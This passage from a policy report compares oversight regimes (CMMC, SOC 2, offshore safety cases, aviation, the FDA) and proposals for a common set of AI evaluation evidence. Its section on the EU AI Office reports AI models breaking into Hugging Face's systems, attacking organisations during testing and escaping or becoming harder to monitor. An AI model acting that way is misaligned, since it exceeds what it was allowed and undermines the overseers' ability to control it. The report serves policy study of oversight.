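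|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company, or an accredited private firm if the information is defence-related, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

A senior person at the company must also affirm every year that it still complies. Two companies at Level 2 can have the same requirements but be verified differently, depending on how sensitive their information is. This risk-based system standardizes the requirements and puts more effort into checking where a false score would do more harm.

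The programme needed many assessors. According to Coalfire Federal's digest, 8,350 medium and large companies would need a private assessment. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the industry. By December 2025 the programme had authorised 92 assessment firms, about one for every 90 of the medium and large companies. GAO warned in March 2026 that the department hadn't documented how it would cope if there were too few private assessors. Officials planned to rely on waivers, but GAO thought frequent waivers could undermine the purpose of verifying compliance.

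On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the private assessments, which were due to begin on 10 November. It kept the self-assessments and said it would carry out some assessments itself. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cites "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also said there were too few assessors to meet the deadline (*War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026).

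The dispute over cost is partly about what counts as a cost of certification. The department had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. GovConWire reported that the head of the Small Business Administration spoke of compliance costs approaching $600,000. The larger figure probably includes security work as well as the assessment. Much of that work was already required, so a company that had truthfully reported a score of 110 should have had little left to do. Outside verification would have forced a company that had never done the work to pay for it right away.

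The Cyber AB, which accredits the private assessors and so has a stake in the programme, told the department that self-attestation had already failed and that nothing could substitute for third-party verification. Davies said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its review and that over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). She wanted a more dynamic programme that relied less on point-in-time assessments. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's reform task force had since outlined short- and medium-term steps.

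The suspension shows that a regulator can write a detailed standard and still lack the people to verify compliance. The EU faced a similar shortage when national authorities and assessment arrangements for its high-risk duties were late. The suspension doesn't show that outside assessments were inaccurate, because the department stopped them before they became a general requirement.

### What a clean SOC 2 opinion means

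SOC 2 is an audit report for companies that handle other firms' data, such as payroll services and cloud storage providers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. The company also defines the system under review and chooses its own controls, meaning the procedures and technical safeguards it uses to meet the criteria.

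The company then selects and pays an independent accounting firm to give an opinion. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often several months to a year. A clean opinion means the auditor found the description fair and the controls good enough to give reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments under the chosen criteria.

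A company can receive a clean audit opinion without being secure. Suppose two payroll services promise to cancel former employees' access, one within a day and the other within a week. An auditor could reasonably accept both controls and give both companies a clean opinion, even though former employees of the second have longer to misuse their accounts. A weakness in a system that a company left outside the review wouldn't affect the opinion.

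Auditors also test only a sample of cases. If a company cancels access late in 5 percent of cases and an auditor checks 25 at random, the auditor has about a 28 percent chance (0.95<sup>25</sup>) of finding no late ones. Even when auditors find some failures, they can give a clean opinion if they judge that the controls still met the criteria overall. A Type 2 report lists the controls, the tests and any exceptions, so a customer who reads it carefully can learn much more than from a signed federal form or from asking only whether the supplier "has SOC 2".

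Letting the company choose its auditor tempts it to look for a lenient one, much as reporters in the fake hip implant investigation could approach one assessor after another. A common audit format makes lenient audits easier to recognise only if somebody reads the tests as well as the auditor's opinion.

### When a signed score becomes a legal claim

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for public money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest mistake. Private individuals, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

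Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* describes how this worked against one defence contractor. The company had a positive security score on file with the government, while an assessment in its own records gave a score of −142. It did not correct the official score until three months after the Justice Department subpoenaed it, and it later settled for $4.6 million. The case was one of seven cybersecurity settlements under the Act that the department announced in 2025.

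The scoring method made the contradiction unusually clear. If the company had promised only "adequate" security, its lawyers could have argued about what was adequate for a business of its size. A score based on 110 listed requirements left much less room for argument, and the company's own records showed that the score was wrong. The case fits the prediction that authorities find a proven lie easier to punish than weak evidence.

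But we can't tell from seven settlements how many false scores the government has missed. The Act also works poorly against a company that sincerely overrates itself, like the aircraft parts maker that mistook written policies for working safeguards. That manufacturer might have been careless without being reckless, and its records would contain no lower score for investigators to find.

The department has tried to make responsibility clearer. Its 2025 contract rule requires both prime contractors and subcontractors to submit affirmations of continuous compliance, and uses the term "affirming official" for the person responsible (Federal Register, 2025). These affirmations matter more while the private assessments are suspended. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026), from a North Carolina organisation that helps businesses win military contracts, argues that enforcement now depends more on accurate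 self-assessments. The department has signalled that it will reform certification rather than abolish it, so it wants contractors to stay ready to comply, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' guide *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

### How far the record applies to AI

| Scheme | Layers fixed | Who verifies | Main weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
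| Common Criteria, by level | Format and depth of evaluation | An approved laboratory, with government validation | Products at one level could make different claims | The US required fixed profiles with set tests |
| Defence self-scores | Required content, scoring and target score | Mostly the company | Companies doubted their own scores, and at least one kept a false score on file | CMMC added outside assessors, then suspended most of that step; prosecutors used the False Claims Act |
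| SOC 2 | Report structure and broad criteria | A private auditor that the company pays | Clean opinions can cover different controls and systems | Customers can read the detailed tests or ask their own questions |

Independent laboratories evaluated products under Common Criteria, but buyers couldn't compare the claims. Defence contractors' scores were easy to compare, but few people had verified them. An AI authority could expect one of these problems if it set only the measure for hiring software or only the qualifications of the auditor.

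The comparison is weaker for the behaviour of AI systems. An assessor can check many security requirements by observation, such as whether a company encrypts its files or cancels old accounts. Whether hiring software treats qualified women fairly depends on thousands of judgments about different people, and testing it on a sample of office jobs may reveal little about how it treats nursing applicants. Alder could meet all 110 requirements, keeping hackers out and applicants' data private, and still sell software that rejects qualified applicants.

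AI testing is also less mature than Common Criteria testing. Common Criteria laboratories had an agreed methodology and could build profiles from experience with familiar products. When government AI institutes tested a single model, they found that small differences in method could change the results. A fixed AI profile might therefore produce repeatable scores before anyone knew whether those scores measured the right thing.

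Certification could also become outdated. NIST revised its 110 requirements in May 2024, but GAO found that CMMC still used the previous version almost two years later. The programme's training bodies thought that updating their courses and exams could take up to another year. An old checklist remains useful for passwords and encryption because they change slowly, but a two-year-old test of an AI agent may no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

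## Safety and financial regimes that let firms argue their own case

Regulators of oil platforms, nuclear reactors and aircraft have long let each company make its own argument that a design is safe, rather than relying only on a fixed checklist. Their record is the best evidence that oversight can work without uniform submissions, though it includes several disasters.

### Arguing that an oil platform is safe

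Leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. At the time, Britain regulated offshore safety through detailed rules. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp argue that companies concentrated on complying with those rules and had little reason to look for the dangers specific to each platform.

After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, the government required a safety case for every offshore installation. From the end of November 1995, no company could legally operate an installation until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the operator had to show that it managed safety adequately and would reduce the risk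 of major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". In British law, this means adding a safeguard unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

Suppose a platform operator estimates that a fire killing 50 people would happen once in 1,000 years, an average of 0.05 deaths a year. A £2 million wall that halved the risk would prevent half a death over the platform's remaining 20 years, at a cost of £4 million per death prevented. The operator might well have to build it. If the operator instead estimated one such fire in 10,000 years, the cost would be £40 million per death prevented, and the operator could much more easily justify not building the wall. Whether the wall is required can therefore depend on the operator's own estimate, so the regulator needs staff who can challenge that estimate.

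HSE's specialists usually discussed a concern with the operator before putting it in a written note. By the end of March 1995 they had sent 13 notes about problems that operators had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. In a sample of notes, almost 45 percent concerned engineering and another 40 percent hazard analysis. Operators' responses included installing new equipment and protecting escape routes better against fire.

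By the deadline HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. HSE accepted many of the cases only after operators had committed to major improvements, so the lack of refusals does not mean it approved whatever operators submitted.

The government also added specific regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response, and some managers feared a return to detailed rules. HSE's assessors, by contrast, listed the lack of meaningful performance standards for detecting fire and gas among the recurring problems.

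British nuclear operators write safety cases too. They can't simply ignore the Office for Nuclear Regulation's questions, because it can withhold permission to build or start a reactor. When the American manufacturer Westinghouse submitted its AP1000 design, the regulator gave interim acceptance in 2011 but listed 51 issues to resolve. Westinghouse paused the work for several years, and the regulator didn't give final acceptance until 2017.

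### What happened to safety offshore

HSE estimated the early effect from 13 safety cases that contained enough figures. Before the planned improvements, the cases implied four deaths a year across the 13 installations. With the improvements, the figure fell by about 70 percent to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction. Both figures rely on the companies' own risk estimates, and the second assumes some work they hadn't yet done, so the reduction doesn't measure lives saved.

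HSE also doubted that its regulations had caused all of the improvement, because companies were already reacting to Piper Alpha. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. Many managers thought the process was too bureaucratic. Compliance cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

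Acheampong and colleagues studied oil and gas leaks, which can start a fire like Piper Alpha's. After accounting for each installation's age, type, location and water depth, they found that leaks fell by about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2011, or roughly 40 percent in total. But their analysis starts after the regulations did, so they could not compare leaks before and after. The trend was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for oil prices, and they had no data on companies' safety spending or HSE's inspections.

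Offshore Technology reported that leaks fell from an average of 215 a year between 1992 and 2012 to 73 in 2016, although North Sea production had fallen too. Near the thirtieth anniversary of Piper Alpha, HSE still warned operators that they had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers.

Americans took an interest in safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the accident, said the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times that in the North Sea (OE Digital's *Safety case may be in store for US*). The commission recommended a similar approach (Hopkins's *Explaining “Safety Case”*). The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson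 replied that published North Sea data didn't support this. Differences in equipment, working conditions and ways of counting accidents could explain part of any gap between the two regions.

Offshore, HSE used safety cases that companies had written about very different installations to obtain specific improvements, which suggests that oversight can function even when every safety case is different. But nobody has shown that safety cases prevent more deaths than a good set of detailed rules would.

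### A safety case that became paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had largely prepared the aircraft's safety case.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the Nimrod's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people working on it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after over thirty years of service. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", but presented the work as finished without telling the Ministry of Defence these figures. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the result without checking it properly.

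A common form might have made the unfinished entries easier to spot, but a careful reader of the reports could have found them without one. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter cases, written in-house where possible, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors wouldn't start by assuming safety. Offshore operators had faced a milder version of the same problem, as many hired contractors to do the numerical risk analysis and some managers doubted that it was worth the effort.

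If a regulator doesn't read a safety case closely, outsiders usually can't do it instead. British offshore cases, for example, are confidential to the company, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, workers' representatives.

### Settling the evidence before the test

Aviation regulators settle more of the argument in advance. When an aircraft uses new technology that existing rules don't adequately cover, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for it, intended to make it as safe as the existing rules would. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment. It also agrees with the maker on the means of compliance, which are the analyses, inspections and tests that will show whether the aircraft meets each requirement. The evidence can therefore be tailored to one product, but the company can't choose its tests after seeing the results.

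Aircraft software has a more uniform standard, DO-178C, which Zietsman (2026) describes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. It sets five levels of rigour based on how much damage a software failure could do. At the strictest level, the maker must link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that confirm it. Zietsman, who promotes a rival framework for AI documents, notes that aviation authorities have found this hard to apply to neural networks. Developers train these systems on data, so there is no line of code to match with each requirement.

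Agreeing on the evidence early doesn't help if both sides misunderstand the technology. In 2007 the FAA set special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, including a requirement to prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature. Boeing estimated that a battery cell would release hot gas about once in 10 million flight hours. At that rate, the fleet should have had about 0.005 such events in its first 52,000 hours, but two batteries failed in January 2013. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing hadn't designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and that the FAA had missed this.

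In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the safety assessment on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by an international panel of aviation regulators, found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so its staff couldn't easily judge how the system affected the whole aircraft.

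A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. Aviation had established methods and skilled officials, but for MCAS the FAA lacked a crucial test result and a complete independent assessment.

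### Leaking houses and a failing bank

New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code in 1992. The code required walls to keep out water that could cause damage, and it let builders use new materials if a council or private certifier accepted their evidence. Many builders put cladding without a drainage gap over untreated timber frames. Water got in and couldn't dry out, so the frames rotted. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

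The missing evidence concerned how a complete wall would perform over many years. A cladding sheet might resist water in a test but trap it once builders attached it to windows and an untreated frame. Private certifiers also depended on builders for business, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Because the damage took years to appear, builders could repeat the same mistake in thousands of homes before anyone could prove the walls had failed.

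Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, received too little scrutiny from its supervisors. It relied on financial markets for most of its funding, and when those markets froze in August 2007, it couldn't replace the money. In September, customers queued to withdraw their savings. The Financial Services Authority's internal audit in 2008 found that supervisors had allowed up to three years between full assessments, hadn't given the bank a programme for reducing its risks, and had kept poor records of meetings. The authority's procedures hadn't required the papers for those assessments to include a developed financial analysis.

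The authority already had standardized figures for Northern Rock's capital, and these looked healthy, but the bank was short of cash. Supervisors could have asked what would happen if it could no longer borrow in the markets, and the authority's broad principles would have supported the question.

### What the American medical regulator sees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices before sale. Most makers seek clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the evidence varies by device. Companies can discuss their plans with FDA specialists before applying, and reviewers can put an application on hold until they receive more data. The agency also lets a maker specify in advance how an algorithm may change and what performance it must maintain, as Zietsman describes.

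The public sees much less. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 kinds of information, and the average score was 3.3. Nearly half the devices had no reported clinical study, and over half had no reported performance measure. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA published good-practice principles in 2021.

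These scores show that doctors and patients often can't compare devices. The FDA may still have had performance data when it cleared them, because its reviewers see a much longer confidential file.

Recalls offer a limited check on those reviews. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, and that recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. This suggests that some devices needed more evidence before clearance, although a recall also means someone found the fault.

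### What makes up for varied evidence

Where these regimes worked, officials had the expertise to question a company, access to the evidence behind its argument, and the power to keep asking. It also helped that they regulated relatively few products and that companies faced serious penalties. AI regulators have some of these advantages, but they vary with the product:

| | HSE and offshore oil, 1995 | AI Office and general-purpose models | National authorities and hiring software, from December 2027 |
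|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | Specialists in engineering and risk | More than 40 people in the AI safety unit | Varies by country |
| Access | The full safety case and the installation | Documents, models and company staff | The technical file, data and sometimes source code |
| When it can ask | Before it accepts the case | Usually after release | Usually after sale |
| Number to oversee | 225 existing installations | More than 30 companies in its copyright inquiry alone | Potentially thousands of high-risk systems of all kinds |
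| Penalties | Prosecution, and no operation without acceptance | Fines, corrective measures and removal from the market | Fines, corrective measures and removal from the market |

The biggest difference is timing. HSE could keep a platform idle until the operator answered its questions, but AI companies can usually keep selling while an authority investigates.

### The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

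Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were an early test of these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic said its models had attacked three organisations during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Office can now demand documents, access models and require companies to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also interview company staff, and the Commission has launched a confidential channel for whistleblowers (ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)). If officials couldn't find an omission like the one in the 737 MAX assessment from a company's documents, an employee might reveal it.

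In August the EU AI Office asked companies how they tested models for cybersecurity risks, prevented unauthorised actions and responded when a model escaped, according to Mondaq's *AI Round-Up August 2026* (2026). It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews).

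In November the Commission asked both companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

A common incident report could have shown the number and location of the incidents from the start. The Commission was still asking about them nearly four months after the first disclosures, though it may have been verifying figures it already had. The questions about changes in safety practice are harder to standardize, because a useful answer depends on how each company's safeguards failed.

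By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act, which exempts research, covers models that escape during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, better evidence about the break-ins may not be enough for a penalty.

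### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. ABC News reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. These groups may overlap. In late September, the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

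Pour Demain, a policy group that wants stronger enforcement, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Money may also be a constraint. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that Britain's AI institute started with.

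Forty specialists might be enough to question the few companies that make the most capable models. But an AI company can release several models in a year, each of which may need new tests, while an oil platform can stay in service for decades. Pour Demain and other groups argued in an open letter, summarised in Uuk's November newsletter, that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify for itself what companies claim about computing power and test results.

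National authorities will find it harder to question every company that makes high-risk systems. The appliedAI Institute's reviewers put 142 startups in the high-risk tier in Germany alone. If each company chose its own measures and an official needed two weeks to understand its file, one person would need more than five years to get through them all. The authority would have to hire many more experts, examine only a sample, or ask all the companies for some of the same facts.

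## What a minimum common set of evidence would contain

Since 2025, researchers and standards bodies have drafted several lists of facts that officials could collect from every company. The lists differ mainly in which layers of standardization they would specify.

### What the proposals would standardize

The most detailed list, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) revised the criteria after comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. A developer that follows STREAM names the exact version it tested, lists the safeguards that were on, describes how it tried to bring out the model's full ability, and gives the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty. It also states whether it chose its danger threshold before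 or after the test. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an outsider, such as a government testing institute, and publish the outsider's statement instead.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could run a weak test, describe it perfectly and get full marks, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They had five people score two model reports using a draft, then clarified the wording. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) tested STREAM on three reports that developers had published before the standard existed, so its results don't show whether developers will follow it.

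*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a short card for reporting the results of AI tests in general. The card has fixed fields for languages, benchmarks, measures, safety results and outside risk assessments, but it doesn't require any particular test, because that could burden developers with computing costs. The fixed fields make gaps easy to see. The researchers filled in cards for three models, and the one for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, has "N.A" in every safety field.

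*Evaluation Cards*, the project whose audit found many missing test settings, fills in its records automatically from existing sources. The researchers didn't want to give developers another form, since earlier ones had seen little use. Their site already covers thousands of models without needing developers' cooperation. But software can't recover a failed test that nobody published, and the project leaves it to separate registers to record commitments made before a test.

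The US standards agency, NIST, is preparing a formal standard. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), published in July, contains the agency's draft templates for datasets and models. Only one of the eight main fields for a model is compulsory, the one that identifies the model. Evaluation is optional, so a developer could publish a document without any test results and truthfully declare that it conforms. A stricter default version recommends evaluation results but leaves confidence intervals and outside tests optional.

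The draft's most useful feature may be its "profiles", which let anyone make optional fields compulsory for a particular sector, region or level of risk. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to send the final version to a private-sector-led committee that could propose it as an international standard. The standard would be voluntary. NIST's outline for a companion standard, *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*, puts specific test methods in an appendix because they vary so much and some are immature.

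*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable manifest that would accompany an AI product, as a software bill of materials (SBOM) accompanies software. It would describe bias, energy use and the origin of the data in common fields, while each country kept its own legal limits. Developers would have to report an overall fairness measure and one for subgroups, but they could choose which measures to use. If Alder's and Birch's files used different measures, a computer could read both but could not rank them on fairness.

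Other proposals concern what happens to evidence after a company reports it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most capable systems and their developers. At Level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At Level 2, they see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. At Level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends Level 1 as a starting point and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and describes Levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

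In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose a Validity Case, which starts from the claim an institution uses to justify a decision. One of their examples is hiring software that accurately predicts how long people will stay in a job. That accuracy doesn't support an employer's conclusion that an applicant with a low score lacks diligence, since people also leave because of bad conditions or better offers. The institution would state its claim and the evidence for it, and independent reviewers would examine both. If the evidence fell short, the institution would have to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider its decisions.

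*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a fixed test method and pass threshold. An authority first decides what failure rate is acceptable and under what operating conditions. Statistical software then feeds the system many slightly altered inputs and estimates the highest plausible failure rate, without access to the system's internal workings. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1 percent of the true figure. The method assumes that certain scores follow a bell curve, which isn't true of every kind of system, and it doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

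| Proposal | Layers it would make common | Who verifies | Trial or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Format and required content, for chemical and biological tests | Any reader can score the report; an outsider vouches for withheld details | Small scoring trials |
| EvalCards | Format and some required content | Mostly left open, with a field for outside assessments | Sample cards for three models |
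| Evaluation Cards | Format, with warnings about missing content | The site shows whether a developer or an outsider reported each score | Running online |
| NIST's documentation draft | Format and very little required content | Left to any certification scheme that adopts it | Public draft |
| AI Assurance Levels | Who verifies, with what access | Independent auditors | Level 1 matches the best current practice |
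| Validity Case | Required content, built around one claim | Independent reviewers | Worked examples |
| Statistical certification | Test method and pass threshold | Anyone who can run the system can repeat the test | Demonstration on an automated braking system |
| Risk manifests | Format, and content on bias, energy and data | Software can check the format, and auditors the facts | A proposed schema |

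### Facts that an official can't replace

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both find it 94 percent accurate. Hospital A introduced the model at random, so it can compare results with and without it. It also records when doctors overrule the model and checks whether its performance drifts. Hospital B has only the accuracy figure. Hospital A can therefore justify continued use with much more confidence, even though both hospitals observed the same accuracy.

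Requiring everything Hospital A collects would be expensive. We can find a minimum by removing one item at a time from a file and asking whether an official could still reach a judgment by making a cautious assumption in its place. Of nine candidate items, five have no workable substitute.

The evidence would identify the exact system and version tested. If Alder doesn't identify what it tested, the cautious assumption is that it tested some other product, which would make the file worthless. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the campaign group's assessment of AI companies, records that Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. One sentence like that is enough if it covers the whole system. Alder's product might combine a general-purpose model with a filter that hides applicants' names, and removing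 the filter could change the shortlist even if the model stayed the same.

NIST's draft would miss that change because it covers only the model. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an advocacy group, had urged NIST to give clearer guidance on whole systems. NIST left this to future work because it considers documentation of whole systems less mature. The minimum set, however, would need only a list of the system's parts and their version numbers.

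The intended use and the claim are also essential. An official could write a claim for Alder, but Alder's tests might have nothing to do with it. The official also needs every test and its result, because a single pass picked from many unreported tests is weak evidence.

The common set would also include the test conditions, because they affect a model's score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) noted that in some hacking tests Anthropic counted a test as passed if any of 30 attempts succeeded, while OpenAI allowed 12 attempts. The same model would therefore tend to score higher by Anthropic's method. Scores also depend on how much effort testers make to get a model's best performance. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, one model's average score rises from 47.3 to 63.7 percent when testers give it better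 supporting software and more computing resources and keep the best of five answers.

Hiring software ranks CVs without special prompting, so the crucial test condition is whose applications the company used. Mukundan and colleagues point out that employers mostly observe the performance of people they hired. A test on past employees therefore can't show how the software treats the kinds of applicants those employers rejected.

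The fifth item is the number of trials and failures.

### How a clean record can support a weaker claim

Suppose one developer reports no serious failures in 100 trials and another reports two in 2,000. The first report doesn't show that its system is safer, because it doesn't rule out a failure rate of 2 percent. A system with that rate would still have a 13 percent chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure.

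A one-sided 95 percent upper bound makes the comparison exact. It is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5 percent of the time. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the bound solves:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore:

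*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 100 trials with no failures, the bound is about 3 ÷ 100, or 3 percent. With two failures, the numerator rises from 3 to about 6.3, so the bound for 2,000 trials is 6.3 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.31 percent.

| | 0 failures in 100 trials | 2 failures in 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate | 0% | 0.1% |
| 95% upper bound | 3.0% | 0.31% |
| Failures in 100,000 uses at the upper bound | About 3,000 | About 310 |

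The first system may still be safer, and may never fail, but its developer hasn't done enough testing to show it. If an authority required 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 percent, the second system would pass, and the first would need about 300 trials without a failure.

Both reports could describe the same product. If a developer divides 2,000 trials with two failures into 20 batches of 100, at least 18 batches contain no failures. The developer could publish just one of those batches and truthfully report a perfect score, so the count is of little use without the full list of tests.

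The formula assumes the trials are independent. If the 100 trials were ten scenarios run ten times each, and the system always behaved the same way within a scenario, there would be only ten independent trials, and the upper bound would be 26 percent. The developer therefore has to report how many trials there were and how they relate to one another.

The trials must also come from realistic use. A clean record on applications for office jobs puts no limit on the failure rate on applications for nursing jobs. Even the wording of a request can matter. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes in phrasing made leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. Finally, the formula holds only if the tester notices every failure. If the tester misses half of them, the bound for the clean record roughly doubles to 6 percent.

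The 10 percent miss rates in Birch's original report came from only 100 qualified men and 50 qualified women. The upper bounds on those rates are about 16 percent for men and almost 20 percent for women, so the sample is too small to show that the software treats them equally.

No feasible number of trials is enough for very rare disasters. Levy and Perl cite aviation as a model because it requires critical functions such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure rule, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show this by testing alone. An official who wants that much confidence needs both test results and an argument about how the system works, such as a safety case.

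### Facts with a cautious substitute

The other four candidates are worth including, but an official can still reach a judgment without them.

If Alder gives no pass threshold, the authority can apply its own. If neither has one, the authority can't base a decision on a score of 60 percent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. A developer that sets a threshold should also record the date, so officials can see whether it chose the figure after learning the result.

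If Alder doesn't identify the tester, the official can assume that Alder tested its own software. This gives Alder a reason to name any outside tester and describe what the tester could see. An outsider who could only submit applications and read the rankings would be easier to mislead than one who also examined the training data and interviewed staff.

Known gaps can be treated similarly, by assuming that a company hasn't tested for anything it doesn't mention. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic's evaluations concentrated on biological risks and included none for chemical risks. An expert could have spotted that from a complete list of tests. But companies also learn of faults from customers, and test reports wouldn't include those. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, suggest giving AI safety flaws common identifiers, as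 the security industry does for software vulnerabilities. Two customers with different suppliers could then tell whether they had the same flaw.

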